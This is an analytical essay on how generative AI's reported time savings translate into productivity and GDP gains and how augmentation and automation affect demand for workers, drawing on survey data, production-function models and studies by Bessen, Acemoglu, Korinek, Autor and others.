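The survey figure of 2.2 percent is a share of work hours, while the forecasts are for output, so the hours saved must be converted to output before the two can be compared. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) converted savings of 1.6 percent of all work hours into a labour productivity gain of up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. At the same ratio, the 2.17 percent of hours saved in the second quarter of 2026 implies a gain of about 1.8 percent.

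### How hours become output

Their starting point is a standard production function, an equation that links an economy's output to its labour and capital:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent 1 − α is the labour share. It is set at 57 percent in the first estimate, so 1 percent more labour with the same capital raises output by about 0.57 percent.

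The model weights each person's hours by their wage, on the assumption that competition makes employers pay people what their work is worth. Time saved with AI then counts as extra hours of labour:

rise in output ≈ labour share × (pay-weighted hours saved ÷ pay-weighted hours worked)

Suppose an office has two people who each work 40 hours a week. A manager on $60 an hour saves two hours with AI, and an assistant on $20 an hour doesn't use it. Together they save 2.5 percent of their hours. But the manager's two hours are worth $120 out of a wage bill of $3,200, so the pay-weighted saving is 3.75 percent. Multiplying that by 57 percent gives a 2.1 percent rise in output.

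AI users earn more than average nationally too. In the first estimate, for November 2024, weighting by pay raised the saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent, and adjusting for the labour share then reduced it to the 1.1 percent that the St. Louis Fed reported. The two adjustments partly cancel out, so the productivity gain is about four-fifths of the hours saved. Without the weighting, saving 2.17 percent of hours would raise output by only 1.2 or 1.3 percent.

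The calculation also assumes that hours and capital stay the same, that one person's work can replace another's, and that workers spend all the time they save on producing more. The last assumption is the most doubtful, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates depend on it. If workers rest for half the time they save, the gain is 0.9 percent instead of 1.8. Weighting by pay may also exaggerate the gain. An hour that a manager saves on formatting slides is worth $60 to the firm only if there is useful managing left to do.

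### Which forecasts the survey falls short of

A gain of 1.8 percent is far below 7 percent but already above the lowest forecasts. Acemoglu expected AI to raise TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, and Arnon expected 1.5 percent by 2035. The figures are comparable because output, labour productivity and TFP all rise by the same 1.8 percent when hours and capital are unchanged.

So either AI is well ahead of these forecasts, or workers overstate their savings, or much of the saved time produces nothing. AI use does seem to be ahead of the forecasts. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6 percent of work after a decade, but Bick and colleagues estimated that workers were already using it in 5.7 percent of their hours, weighted by pay, in late 2024.

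The gap with the higher forecasts is easiest to break down by putting the survey into the formula that Aghion and Bunel used. In the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours, according to The FRED Blog. That work would have made up about 8.3 percent of all hours if people had done it without AI, or roughly 12 percent weighted by pay. (The 12 percent assumes that weighting by pay raises the share of work by as much as it raises the savings.)

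| | Survey, Q2 2026 (%) | Aghion and Bunel, after ten years (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Saving on that work | 26 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| Gain in TFP | 1.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

About two-thirds of the gap comes from how much work people do with AI, and one-third from how much time AI saves on that work. The difference between savings of 26 and 40 percent is larger than it looks, because the percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI. An hour of work with AI saves about 21 minutes at 26 percent and 40 minutes at 40 percent.

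The amount of work done with AI depends on how many people use it and how much each uses it. About two in five workers use AI in a given week, for roughly a sixth of their hours. If everyone else used it as much as current users do and saved as much time, total savings would rise to 5.5 percent of hours, but output would rise by only 3.1 percent because users would no longer earn more than average.

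Adoption alone would therefore close less than half of the gap, so people would also have to use AI for more of their tasks. If everyone used it for twice as many hours as today's users do, at today's saving per hour, output would rise by about 6.3 percent. That is a long way off, since the St. Louis Fed found very few tasks for which even half of workers use AI. Carollo and colleagues also find that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

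Assumptions about capital explain another part of the gap between the survey estimate and GDP forecasts. Bick and colleagues hold capital fixed, which is reasonable over a year or two, but over ten years firms whose staff get more done will want more equipment and premises. If capital grows in line with output in the same production function, the labour share drops out of the formula and output rises by the full pay-weighted saving. The same time savings then raise output by about 3.1 percent instead of 1.8 percent.

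Surveys of users mostly miss the tasks that AI takes over completely, and this omission explains an unknown part of the gap. New products probably explain little of it, because the task-based forecasts leave them out too.

### If savings keep rising at the same rate

In the series from Bick and colleagues, time savings rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If every 1.6 points of time savings raise productivity by 1.3 points, that adds about 0.4 points a year to productivity growth. A 7 percent forecast requires 0.7 points a year. Compared as yearly rates, the forecast is less than twice the survey estimate, rather than about four times as large.

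If savings kept rising by 0.5 points a year, they would reach 7 percent of hours in about 2036. But at the same ratio of productivity gains to time savings, a 7 percent gain in productivity requires saving about 8.6 percent of hours, which would take until about 2039. These dates are extrapolated from six quarters of data and depend heavily on that ratio. The table shows what it would take to raise output by 7 percent under four sets of assumptions.

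| Capital | Who saves the time | Savings needed (% of hours) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in line with output | Mostly better-paid workers, as now | 4.9 | 2031 |
| Grows in line with output | Workers at all pay levels equally | 7.0 | 2036 |
| Fixed | Mostly better-paid workers, as now | 8.6 | 2039 |
| Fixed | Workers at all pay levels equally | 12.3 | 2046 |

None of these dates would clearly contradict Goldman Sachs, whose ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI.

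The trend probably can't continue in its present form, though, because about nine-tenths of the rise so far came from new users. The share of workers who use AI each week has been growing by about 8.5 percentage points a year, and at that pace every worker in the country would be a weekly user by 2033. If savings per user stayed at 5.5 percent, total savings would stop rising at 5.5 percent of hours. In practice they would stop below that level, because some jobs have little use for AI.

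Any further rise would have to come from users saving more time. If four in five workers use AI every week, the average user would have to save 4.3 hours in a 40-hour week, about twice as much as now, for total savings to reach 8.6 percent. The survey by Bick and colleagues could hardly record an average that high without higher answer options.

Savings could also grow faster than they have. Better agents would help with longer tasks, and people who have learned to use AI for one task may try it on others. Employers could reorganise work so that more of it suits AI. But if agents take over tasks completely, productivity could grow faster while reported savings level off.

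Growth in time savings may already be slowing. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, savings rose by only 0.36 percentage points. At that rate, they would reach 8.6 percent of hours in about 2044 instead of 2039. One year of noisy data isn't enough to establish a slowdown, but it shows how much the projected date depends on the quarter the trend is measured from.

### What the official statistics show

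If AI is saving this much time and workers are using that time productively, official productivity statistics should eventually show it. US productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the steadier figure for the year, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives the figure for 2025.

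| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| Q4 2019 to Q3 2026 | 2.2 |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.5 |
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 2.1 |

By comparison, the survey implies that AI added about 0.3 points to productivity growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. An effect that small is hard to detect in these data. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimates of hours worked, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, that increase adds about 1 percent to the level of productivity, more than half the entire estimated effect of AI.

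Bick and colleagues made a rough comparison between their estimate of 1.3 percent and the recent pickup in productivity growth. Productivity grew by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16 percent a year from ChatGPT's release to the second quarter of 2025. The difference adds up to 1.89 points, so their estimate could account for about two-thirds of it. But Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the pickup to other causes, mainly because it began before ChatGPT existed and whatever caused it then could have continued.

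TFP offers a stricter test because it removes the effect of extra capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also adjusts it for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that this adjusted measure grew by 0.07 percent in the four quarters to early 2026. Reported time savings rose by 0.54 points over the same period, which should have added about 0.4 points to TFP.

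Either something else reduced TFP by about 0.4 points, or much of the extra time saved didn't turn into measured output. A single year's TFP is too unreliable to show which. But the figure makes it harder to argue that AI is causing the present productivity boom.

### Do industries that save more time grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids some of the problems with national figures, because anything that raises productivity equally in every industry doesn't affect the comparison. Bick and colleagues compared each industry's time savings with how far its productivity growth had risen above its pre-pandemic trend. Industries with savings one percentage point higher had productivity growth 2.7 points faster, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

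The researchers stress that this doesn't show that AI caused the faster growth. The correlation was 0.32, so savings explain only about 10 percent of the variation between industries. With around 20 industries, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in six.

The effect is also suspiciously large. In their own production model, if workers in an industry save an additional 1 percent of their hours, output rises by well under 1 percent. An effect of 2.7 points is several times too large to come from the reported savings alone. Automation that workers don't report could explain some of the excess, but so could anything else the industries with high savings have in common. Software and professional services firms, for instance, use AI heavily and also moved much of their work online during the pandemic.

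Luck ran a similar comparison and found no such pattern. He tried six measures of how exposed industries are to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up after 2022. But his industry data end in 2024, and exposure isn't the same as time saved. The two results are compatible if AI's effect was too small to detect by 2024 and has grown since, but they are equally compatible with AI having no effect.

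### The business cycle and the data centres

Luck's explanation is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. Suppose an insurer kept 100 claims handlers through the pandemic but had work for only 95. If five leave and the insurer doesn't replace them, the other 95 settle the same number of claims. Output per hour rises by about 5 percent without any new technology.

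The national figures fit this account fairly well. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Luck also found that hours growth slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers, even when he accounted for AI exposure.

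This explanation should become less convincing with time, because firms can let surplus workers go only once. If productivity is still growing by more than 2 percent a year in 2027 or 2028, surplus workers from 2021 can hardly be the reason. The latest quarter already looks a little different, because output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours were almost flat. But one quarter proves little, and the bureau revised the previous quarter's productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

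Investment in data centres is another possible cause. The Richmond Fed puts AI investment at nearly 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But AI investment added less to US output than the spending suggests, because GDP excludes imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $80 million of their value comes from abroad, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $20 million.

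Data centres can raise national productivity without saving office workers any time. Once built, they produce valuable computing services with very few staff, so output per hour rises. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore distinguishes between growth from AI investment and changes in how the rest of the economy works, and finds limited signs of such changes. But data centres probably aren't the main cause of the productivity pickup either. Luck calculates that the country's total capital input is growing more slowly than before the pandemic, despite data-centre construction.

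A small set of industries also accounts for most of the recent pickup in productivity, according to a Kansas City Fed analysis cited by Fortune (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though its effect isn't clear in the national data. Some of those firms may well be right that AI is raising their own productivity, but executives also have good reason to tell investors that expensive software is paying off.

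### Why productivity might fall before it rises

Many economists expected the statistics to show little at this stage. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains appeared only in the late 1990s. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) argues that the effect should be minimal while adoption is low, and that larger gains will take time and complementary investment.

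A stronger version of the argument is that a new technology can lower measured productivity at first. Firms have to train people, reorganise their data and redesign their procedures before they get the full benefit. Productivity statistics include the hours spent on this investment but mostly leave the investment itself out of output.

Suppose a claims office normally settles 500 claims in 1,000 hours. In its first year with AI, the staff spend 50 of those hours setting up the system, and AI saves them 20 hours of work on claims. They settle 485 claims, so measured productivity falls by 3 percent. If the setup work counted as output, valued at the 25 claims the staff normally settle in 50 hours, productivity would have risen by 2 percent.

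A few years later the setup is finished, and AI saves the equivalent of 100 hours. The office settles 550 claims, and measured productivity is 10 percent higher than before AI. This time the statistics slightly overstate the technology's contribution, because some of the gain is a return on setup work that was never recorded. Economists call this dip and later rise in measured productivity a productivity J-curve.

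The hidden investment wouldn't have to be very large to explain the missing TFP growth. To offset a gain of 0.4 points in a year, the average worker would have to spend about 20 more minutes a week on setup, training and experiments than the year before. That seems possible in a year when so many people started using AI, but nobody has measured it. Survey respondents probably don't subtract this time either, since the question is about how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

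The argument can be used to explain away almost any disappointing result. A technology that will never raise productivity also shows no gains in its early years, and computers are a famous example of delayed gains partly because the gains eventually came. The argument would be more convincing if productivity were now growing faster at firms that finished reorganising early than at similar firms that started late. Setup work lowers measured productivity growth only while it is increasing, so the gains should start to appear once it levels off.

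### Which disagreements remain

Much of the gap between 2.2 percent and 7 percent arises because the two figures measure different things. If time savings keep rising by 0.5 percentage points of hours a year, they rise by about 0.7 points a year when weighted by pay. If capital grows in line with output, GDP also rises by an extra 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over ten years. The survey trend then nearly matches the Goldman Sachs forecast for world GDP, at least for the United States.

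That match depends on saved time becoming output and on savings continuing to rise after most people who have a use for AI have started using it. These are the two assumptions in real dispute, and the TFP figures give some reason to doubt the first.

Forecasters and survey researchers disagree even about how much AI has raised productivity so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, while the survey's figure, before weighting by pay, is 8.3 percent. Their figures imply that AI has raised TFP by 0.3 or 0.4 percent, about a fifth of what the survey implies. Their estimate is deliberately cautious and the survey's is rough, so the truth may well lie between the two, but the official statistics are too imprecise to settle the disagreement.

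Forecasts of much faster growth remain the furthest from the survey. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, about twice what the survey trend implies even when capital keeps pace. Growth that fast would require much better tools, or AI that does a large amount of work without workers, because small yearly increases in the time workers save won't produce it.

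## How augmentation and automation change the demand for workers

If AI cuts the time an occupation's work takes by 5 percent, employers won't necessarily want 5 percent fewer workers. Suppose a country has 1,000 translators, and AI cuts the hours they need per page by 5.5 percent, roughly what the average AI user in the RPS reports saving. If customers want the same number of pages, about 945 translators can do the work. But each page costs less to produce, and if the price falls, customers may order more.

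How much more they order depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives a simple rule:

change in employment ≈ (elasticity of demand − 1) × productivity gain

Higher productivity lowers the price, so sales rise by the elasticity times the productivity gain. Each page also needs less labour, which is why the rule subtracts one from the elasticity. The table applies this reasoning to the translators, with exact figures.

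| Elasticity of demand | Change in pages ordered (%) | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 945 |
| 0.5 | +2.9 | 972 |
| 1 | +5.8 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | +8.9 | 1,029 |

The rule assumes that translators still do the work, that their pay and their customers' incomes stay the same, that wages are the only cost, and that competition forces translators to pass the whole saving on to customers. Relaxing either of the last two assumptions raises the elasticity needed to keep all 1,000 translators employed. If wages make up only 60 percent of the price and other costs don't change, the price falls by 3.3 percent instead of 5.5, and the elasticity has to be about 1.7. If wages are the only cost but translation agencies keep half of the saving as profit, it has to be about 2.

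Many white-collar workers also produce something their employer doesn't sell. If accounting makes up 1 percent of the cost of a car, saving 5.5 percent of the accountants' time lowers the cost of the car by about 0.06 percent, too little to increase sales much. The manufacturer will need fewer accountants unless its managers want more accounting.

### What happened in cloth, steel and cars

Demand has sometimes grown fast enough to outweigh very large labour savings. Bessen reports that output per worker in American cotton cloth rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while consumption rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later productivity gains reduced employment. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, and steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

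Bessen attributes most of this reversal to falling elasticities, which he estimates at the beginning and end of each industry's data.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, people bought little beyond their first set of clothes, so a lower price led them to use cloth in many new ways, such as for curtains. Once they had all the clothes and curtains they wanted, further price cuts hardly increased demand. The elasticities are uncertain because they come from a fitted model that leaves out close substitutes and new products, but the model follows actual demand closely over more than a century. Trade also explains some of the later job losses, especially in textiles after 1995.

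Some white-collar services may still be at the early stage. Many people would like legal or financial advice but can't afford it, and most documents never get translated. Demand for statutory audits and tax returns is probably much less elastic, since the law largely determines how many are needed. Bessen treats the elasticity of demand for services that AI affects as an open research question.

Even if total employment holds up, people may have to change industries. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expects some industries to shrink and others to grow, which could force workers into difficult moves that require new skills.

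Bessen's rule doesn't apply when AI does the whole job, but he found that automation has very rarely replaced whole jobs in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. He forecast in 2018 that AI would mostly automate parts of jobs, but AI could do far less office work then than it can now.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

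*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides the effect of technology on labour demand into three main forces. It measures labour demand by the total wage bill, which falls if employers cut either jobs or pay.

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. The machine also lowers costs, so the economy produces more and needs more labour for the tasks people still do. This productivity effect can be larger or smaller than the displacement effect. New tasks for people also raise labour demand directly. In offices, computers took over some clerical work but also created jobs in programming, database design and computer security.

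Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the size of each force in the US economy since the Second World War. The table leaves out some smaller effects, such as shifts between industries.

| Contribution to annual growth in the wage bill per person (percentage points) | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5 | 1.33 |

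In the earlier period, new tasks almost exactly offset displacement, so pay grew about as fast as output. In the later period, they offset only half of it. But slower productivity growth accounts for about three-quarters of the slowdown in wage bill growth.

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these figures from labour's share of income rather than from counts of tasks. They infer displacement from industries where that share fell by more than wages and the cost of capital can explain, and new tasks from industries where it rose. The estimates therefore include the effects of anything else that changes the labour share, such as higher profit margins. If an industry automates old tasks and adds new ones at the same time, the two partly cancel out, and the method understates both.

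New tasks may not help the people who lost the old ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by David Autor and co-authors which finds that new work pays a premium because it requires scarce expertise. A translator who has lost routine work to AI may not have that expertise.

### Why small savings can be worse for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that so-so automation, which saves little, threatens workers more than brilliant automation does. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced many human agents but is generally thought to be of low quality.

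Suppose a phone company pays its agents $5 million a year and replaces them with a system that costs $4.9 million a year. The agents lose $5 million in pay, but the company saves only $100,000. Even if it passes all of this on to customers, their extra spending on other things creates very few jobs. If the system costs $500,000 instead, the agents lose the same amount, but customers have $4.5 million more to spend.

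The expensive system also adds little to national output if its computers would otherwise have gone to other firms. The agents may find other jobs and produce $5 million of something else, but the other firms lose computers that would have produced $4.9 million, so the country gains only $100,000. Those firms now have more job applicants and less equipment for them to use, so wages tend to fall.

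If investors build more computers instead, GDP rises more and wages hold up better. How automation affects pay therefore depends on how much it saves and how easily the economy can add capital.

### How many people AI pushes out of white-collar work

The model by Korinek and colleagues can be used to compare augmentation and automation when both save the same amount per task. It divides workers into white-collar occupations, which AI affects, and all others, which it doesn't affect directly. Its approximate formula for the push out of white-collar work is:

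push ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share of people's tasks that AI affects | 0.30 |
| d | Share of the work in those tasks that is done with AI | 0.40 |
| a | Log gain on work done with AI | 0.45, or a 36 percent lower cost |
| ψ | Share of AI use that is automation | 0 or 1 |
| ρ | New tasks for people per automated task | 0.25 |
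| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 |

The first part of the formula is the work that automation takes from people, minus the new tasks it creates, and the rest is the labour that augmentation frees. The result is the percentage by which employment in other occupations has to grow. White-collar work employs more people than those occupations, so its employment falls by a percentage about 0.6 times as large.

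If all AI use is augmentation, the push is 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.027, and white-collar employment eventually falls by about 1.6 percent. If all AI use is automation, the push is 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.09, and employment eventually falls by about 5.4 percent. The model's exact equations give falls of 1.5 and 6.0 percent. Automation displaces more than three times as many people, although total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent in both cases.

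The automation result may look small, given that AI has taken over 12 percent of all the work people did, or 19 percent of white-collar work. It can be explained with a hypothetical economy of 100 equally large tasks, 62 of them white-collar, with one worker on each. AI takes over 12 white-collar tasks, and three new white-collar tasks appear. That leaves 91 tasks, 53 of them white-collar. As the economy grows richer, demand rises for everything people still do, so the 100 workers spread evenly over the 91 tasks. White-collar work then employs about 58 people instead of 62, a fall of 6 percent. This assumes that everyone who loses a task finds another job.

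The augmentation result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which plays the same role as the elasticity of demand in Bessen's rule. If σ is 0.5, half of the labour that AI saves goes into doing more of the same task. At 1, augmentation would push nobody out of white-collar work, and at 1.5 it would draw people in. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall both below and above 1.

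Anthropic notes that some of the economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. In the model, these occupations could grow if most AI use is augmentation and demand is elastic. Elastic demand wouldn't offset the loss from automation, because σ doesn't appear in that part of the formula. The size of the saving doesn't appear there either, so in the model, automation that saves almost nothing displaces as many people as automation that saves a lot.

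### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues also simulate what happens while people are still looking for new jobs. The table shows their results for the start of 2030 in scenarios where AI raises GDP by 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar employment (% change since mid-2026) | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| White-collar unemployment (%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
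| Unemployment, all workers (%) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| White-collar wage (% above path without AI) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other occupations (% above path without AI) | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Average wage (% above path without AI) | 0 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Labour share (% of national income) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

In the substantial scenario, other occupations gain about seven jobs by 2030 for every ten that white-collar occupations lose. Pay rises in those other occupations because they benefit from a richer economy without having their own work automated. In construction, for example, Anthropic suggests that faster design and permitting could lead to more projects and so to higher pay for builders.

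But workers are slow to move between the two groups. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find work switch groups. Korinek and colleagues assume that switching becomes harder in the substantial and extreme scenarios, when many people with similar skills are looking for work at once. They have no direct evidence of how much harder, because AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers.

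In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital. White-collar workers as a group earn 31 percent less. Keeping their income at what it would have been without AI would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off after the transfer, but Korinek and colleagues point out that no past response to technological change has involved transfers this large.

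The split between lower pay and lost jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the main results, half of the gap between the actual white-collar wage and the wage at which everyone could find work closes each year. The next table shows the extreme scenario at other adjustment speeds.

| Share of the wage gap that closes in a year | White-collar wage (%) | White-collar employment (%) | White-collar unemployment (%) |
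|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, immediately | −42.2 | −1.3 | 2.6 |
| Half | −11.5 | −21.5 | 17.9 |
| A quarter | −2.9 | −25.9 | 21.7 |
| A tenth | +2.8 | −28.5 | 24.0 |

AI does the same work in every row. If wages adjust immediately, employers keep almost all their white-collar staff but pay them 42 percent less than they would have earned without AI. If wages barely move, those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI, but about a quarter of white-collar workers are unemployed. Someone tracking only headcounts, or only the pay of people who still have jobs, could therefore miss a collapse in labour demand.

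Korinek and colleagues say that economists disagree about how fast wages adjust. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests slow adjustment, but people who lose a job and find another often take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent. The assumed speed matters less in the substantial scenario, where white-collar employment falls by 5.0 percent instead of 3.9 percent if only a tenth of the gap closes each year.

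The supply of capital has a larger effect on average wages. If the elasticity of capital supply is 1 instead of 3, average wages end up 1.6 percent below their path without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent below it in the extreme one. If capital supply is fully elastic, they rise by 5.6 and 30.1 percent.

In the model, the less automation saves, the more elastic the supply of capital must be for average wages to rise. In the substantial scenario, where AI cuts the cost of each task by 36 percent, the approximate formula implies that average wages rise if the elasticity of capital supply is above about 1.3. If AI cut the cost of each task by only 10 percent, the elasticity would have to be above about 8, far higher than the 3 that Korinek and colleagues assume.

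The scenarios omit some of the likely harm to displaced workers. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, and a translator who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. The model also leaves out the further job losses that could follow if unemployed people cut their spending.

### Why it matters which tasks disappear

Two occupations can lose similar amounts of work to automation but fare very differently. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two groups of American clerks whose routine tasks computers took over.

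| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers mostly took over the easier parts of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining problems required specialised knowledge, so fewer people could do the job and pay rose by 39 percent. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as compiling inventories and working out prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing goods. Many more people could do that work, and pay fell by 13 percent.

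This explanation assumes that one person has to do all of a job's remaining tasks after some are automated. If an employer could give the difficult accounting problems to one person and the simple ones to another, automating the simple ones wouldn't make the job harder to enter.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated the expertise each task needed from the words in its description, assuming that rare words confined to one field usually indicate specialised work. In occupations that lost easy tasks or gained difficult ones, pay rose relative to other occupations and employment tended to fall. The reverse happened where expertise requirements dropped. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment tending to grow in occupations that gained tasks and shrink in those that lost them.

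Autor and Thompson argue that employment of inventory clerks grew because more people qualified for the job and accepted lower pay. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that employers wanted more clerks at the old wage. The spread of large warehouses probably increased demand too, which is one reason to put more weight on the 303 occupations than on this pair.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Computers let each clerk do more, and firms may not have wanted any more bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above one. If the elasticity was lower, Bessen's rule would predict the fall in employment without any shortage of expertise, although it wouldn't explain why pay rose so much.

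### When the remaining tasks become bottlenecks

Automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The name refers to the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure scores overstate displacement when the value of doing one task well depends on how well another is done. Suppose a consultant spends 20 hours on research for a client and 20 on advice, the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it, and the value of her work is the two qualities multiplied together. Her work is then worth 20 × 20, or 400. If AI can do the research just as well, she can spend all 40 hours on advice, and her work is worth 20 × 40, or 800. An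 exposure score would show that AI can do half her job, but she is now worth twice as much to her employer.

The same example shows why adoption can be sudden. If the AI's research has a quality of 9, the total is 9 × 40, or 360, so the firm is better off without it. At 11, the total is 440 and the firm should switch. AI might improve gradually for years with no effect on the consultant's job, and then take over half of it within months.

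The example probably overstates the consultant's gain, because doubling the time she spends on advice is unlikely to make it twice as good. The gain also disappears if AI can give the advice too. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, similarly concludes that, across the whole economy, automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for people in the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it.

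Simple jobs are less protected from automation. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas points out that introducing AI is expensive, so a firm has more reason to do it if it can automate an entire job. That is easier when the job consists of only two or three tasks.

Firms can also redesign jobs around the tasks that remain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a hospital where AI has begun to read scans. The hospital could ask its radiologists both to advise other doctors and to supervise the AI, or it could hire a specialist to supervise it. A radiologist who is good at reading scans but poor at explaining them might lose out either way.

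Gans was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will fill their time with the other 10 percent. Each lawyer would then handle ten times as many cases, assuming the remaining work on a case takes as long as before. If the price per case also fell by 90 percent, an elasticity of 1 would bring in just enough new cases to keep every lawyer employed. With an elasticity of 0.5, only about a third would still have work.

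The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over such a large price cut, because demand for cloth, steel and cars became increasingly satiated as they got cheaper. Cotton consumption grew 100-fold, but that took most of a century. Lawyers might need less growth than that if they used some of the saved time to do better work. If they spent three times as long on the strategy for each case, and clients were willing to pay for it, a little over three times as many cases would keep them all busy.

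## What employment and pay data show so far

US employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, with no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But young people have found it much harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of that difficulty is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The disagreement centres on *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The study follows a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure, using task ratings from Eloundou and co-authors.

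| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6 |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth | +4 |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10 |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11 |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10 |

For every 100 young workers each group of occupations had at the start, the group less exposed to AI now has 110 and the more exposed group has 89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent below 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs.

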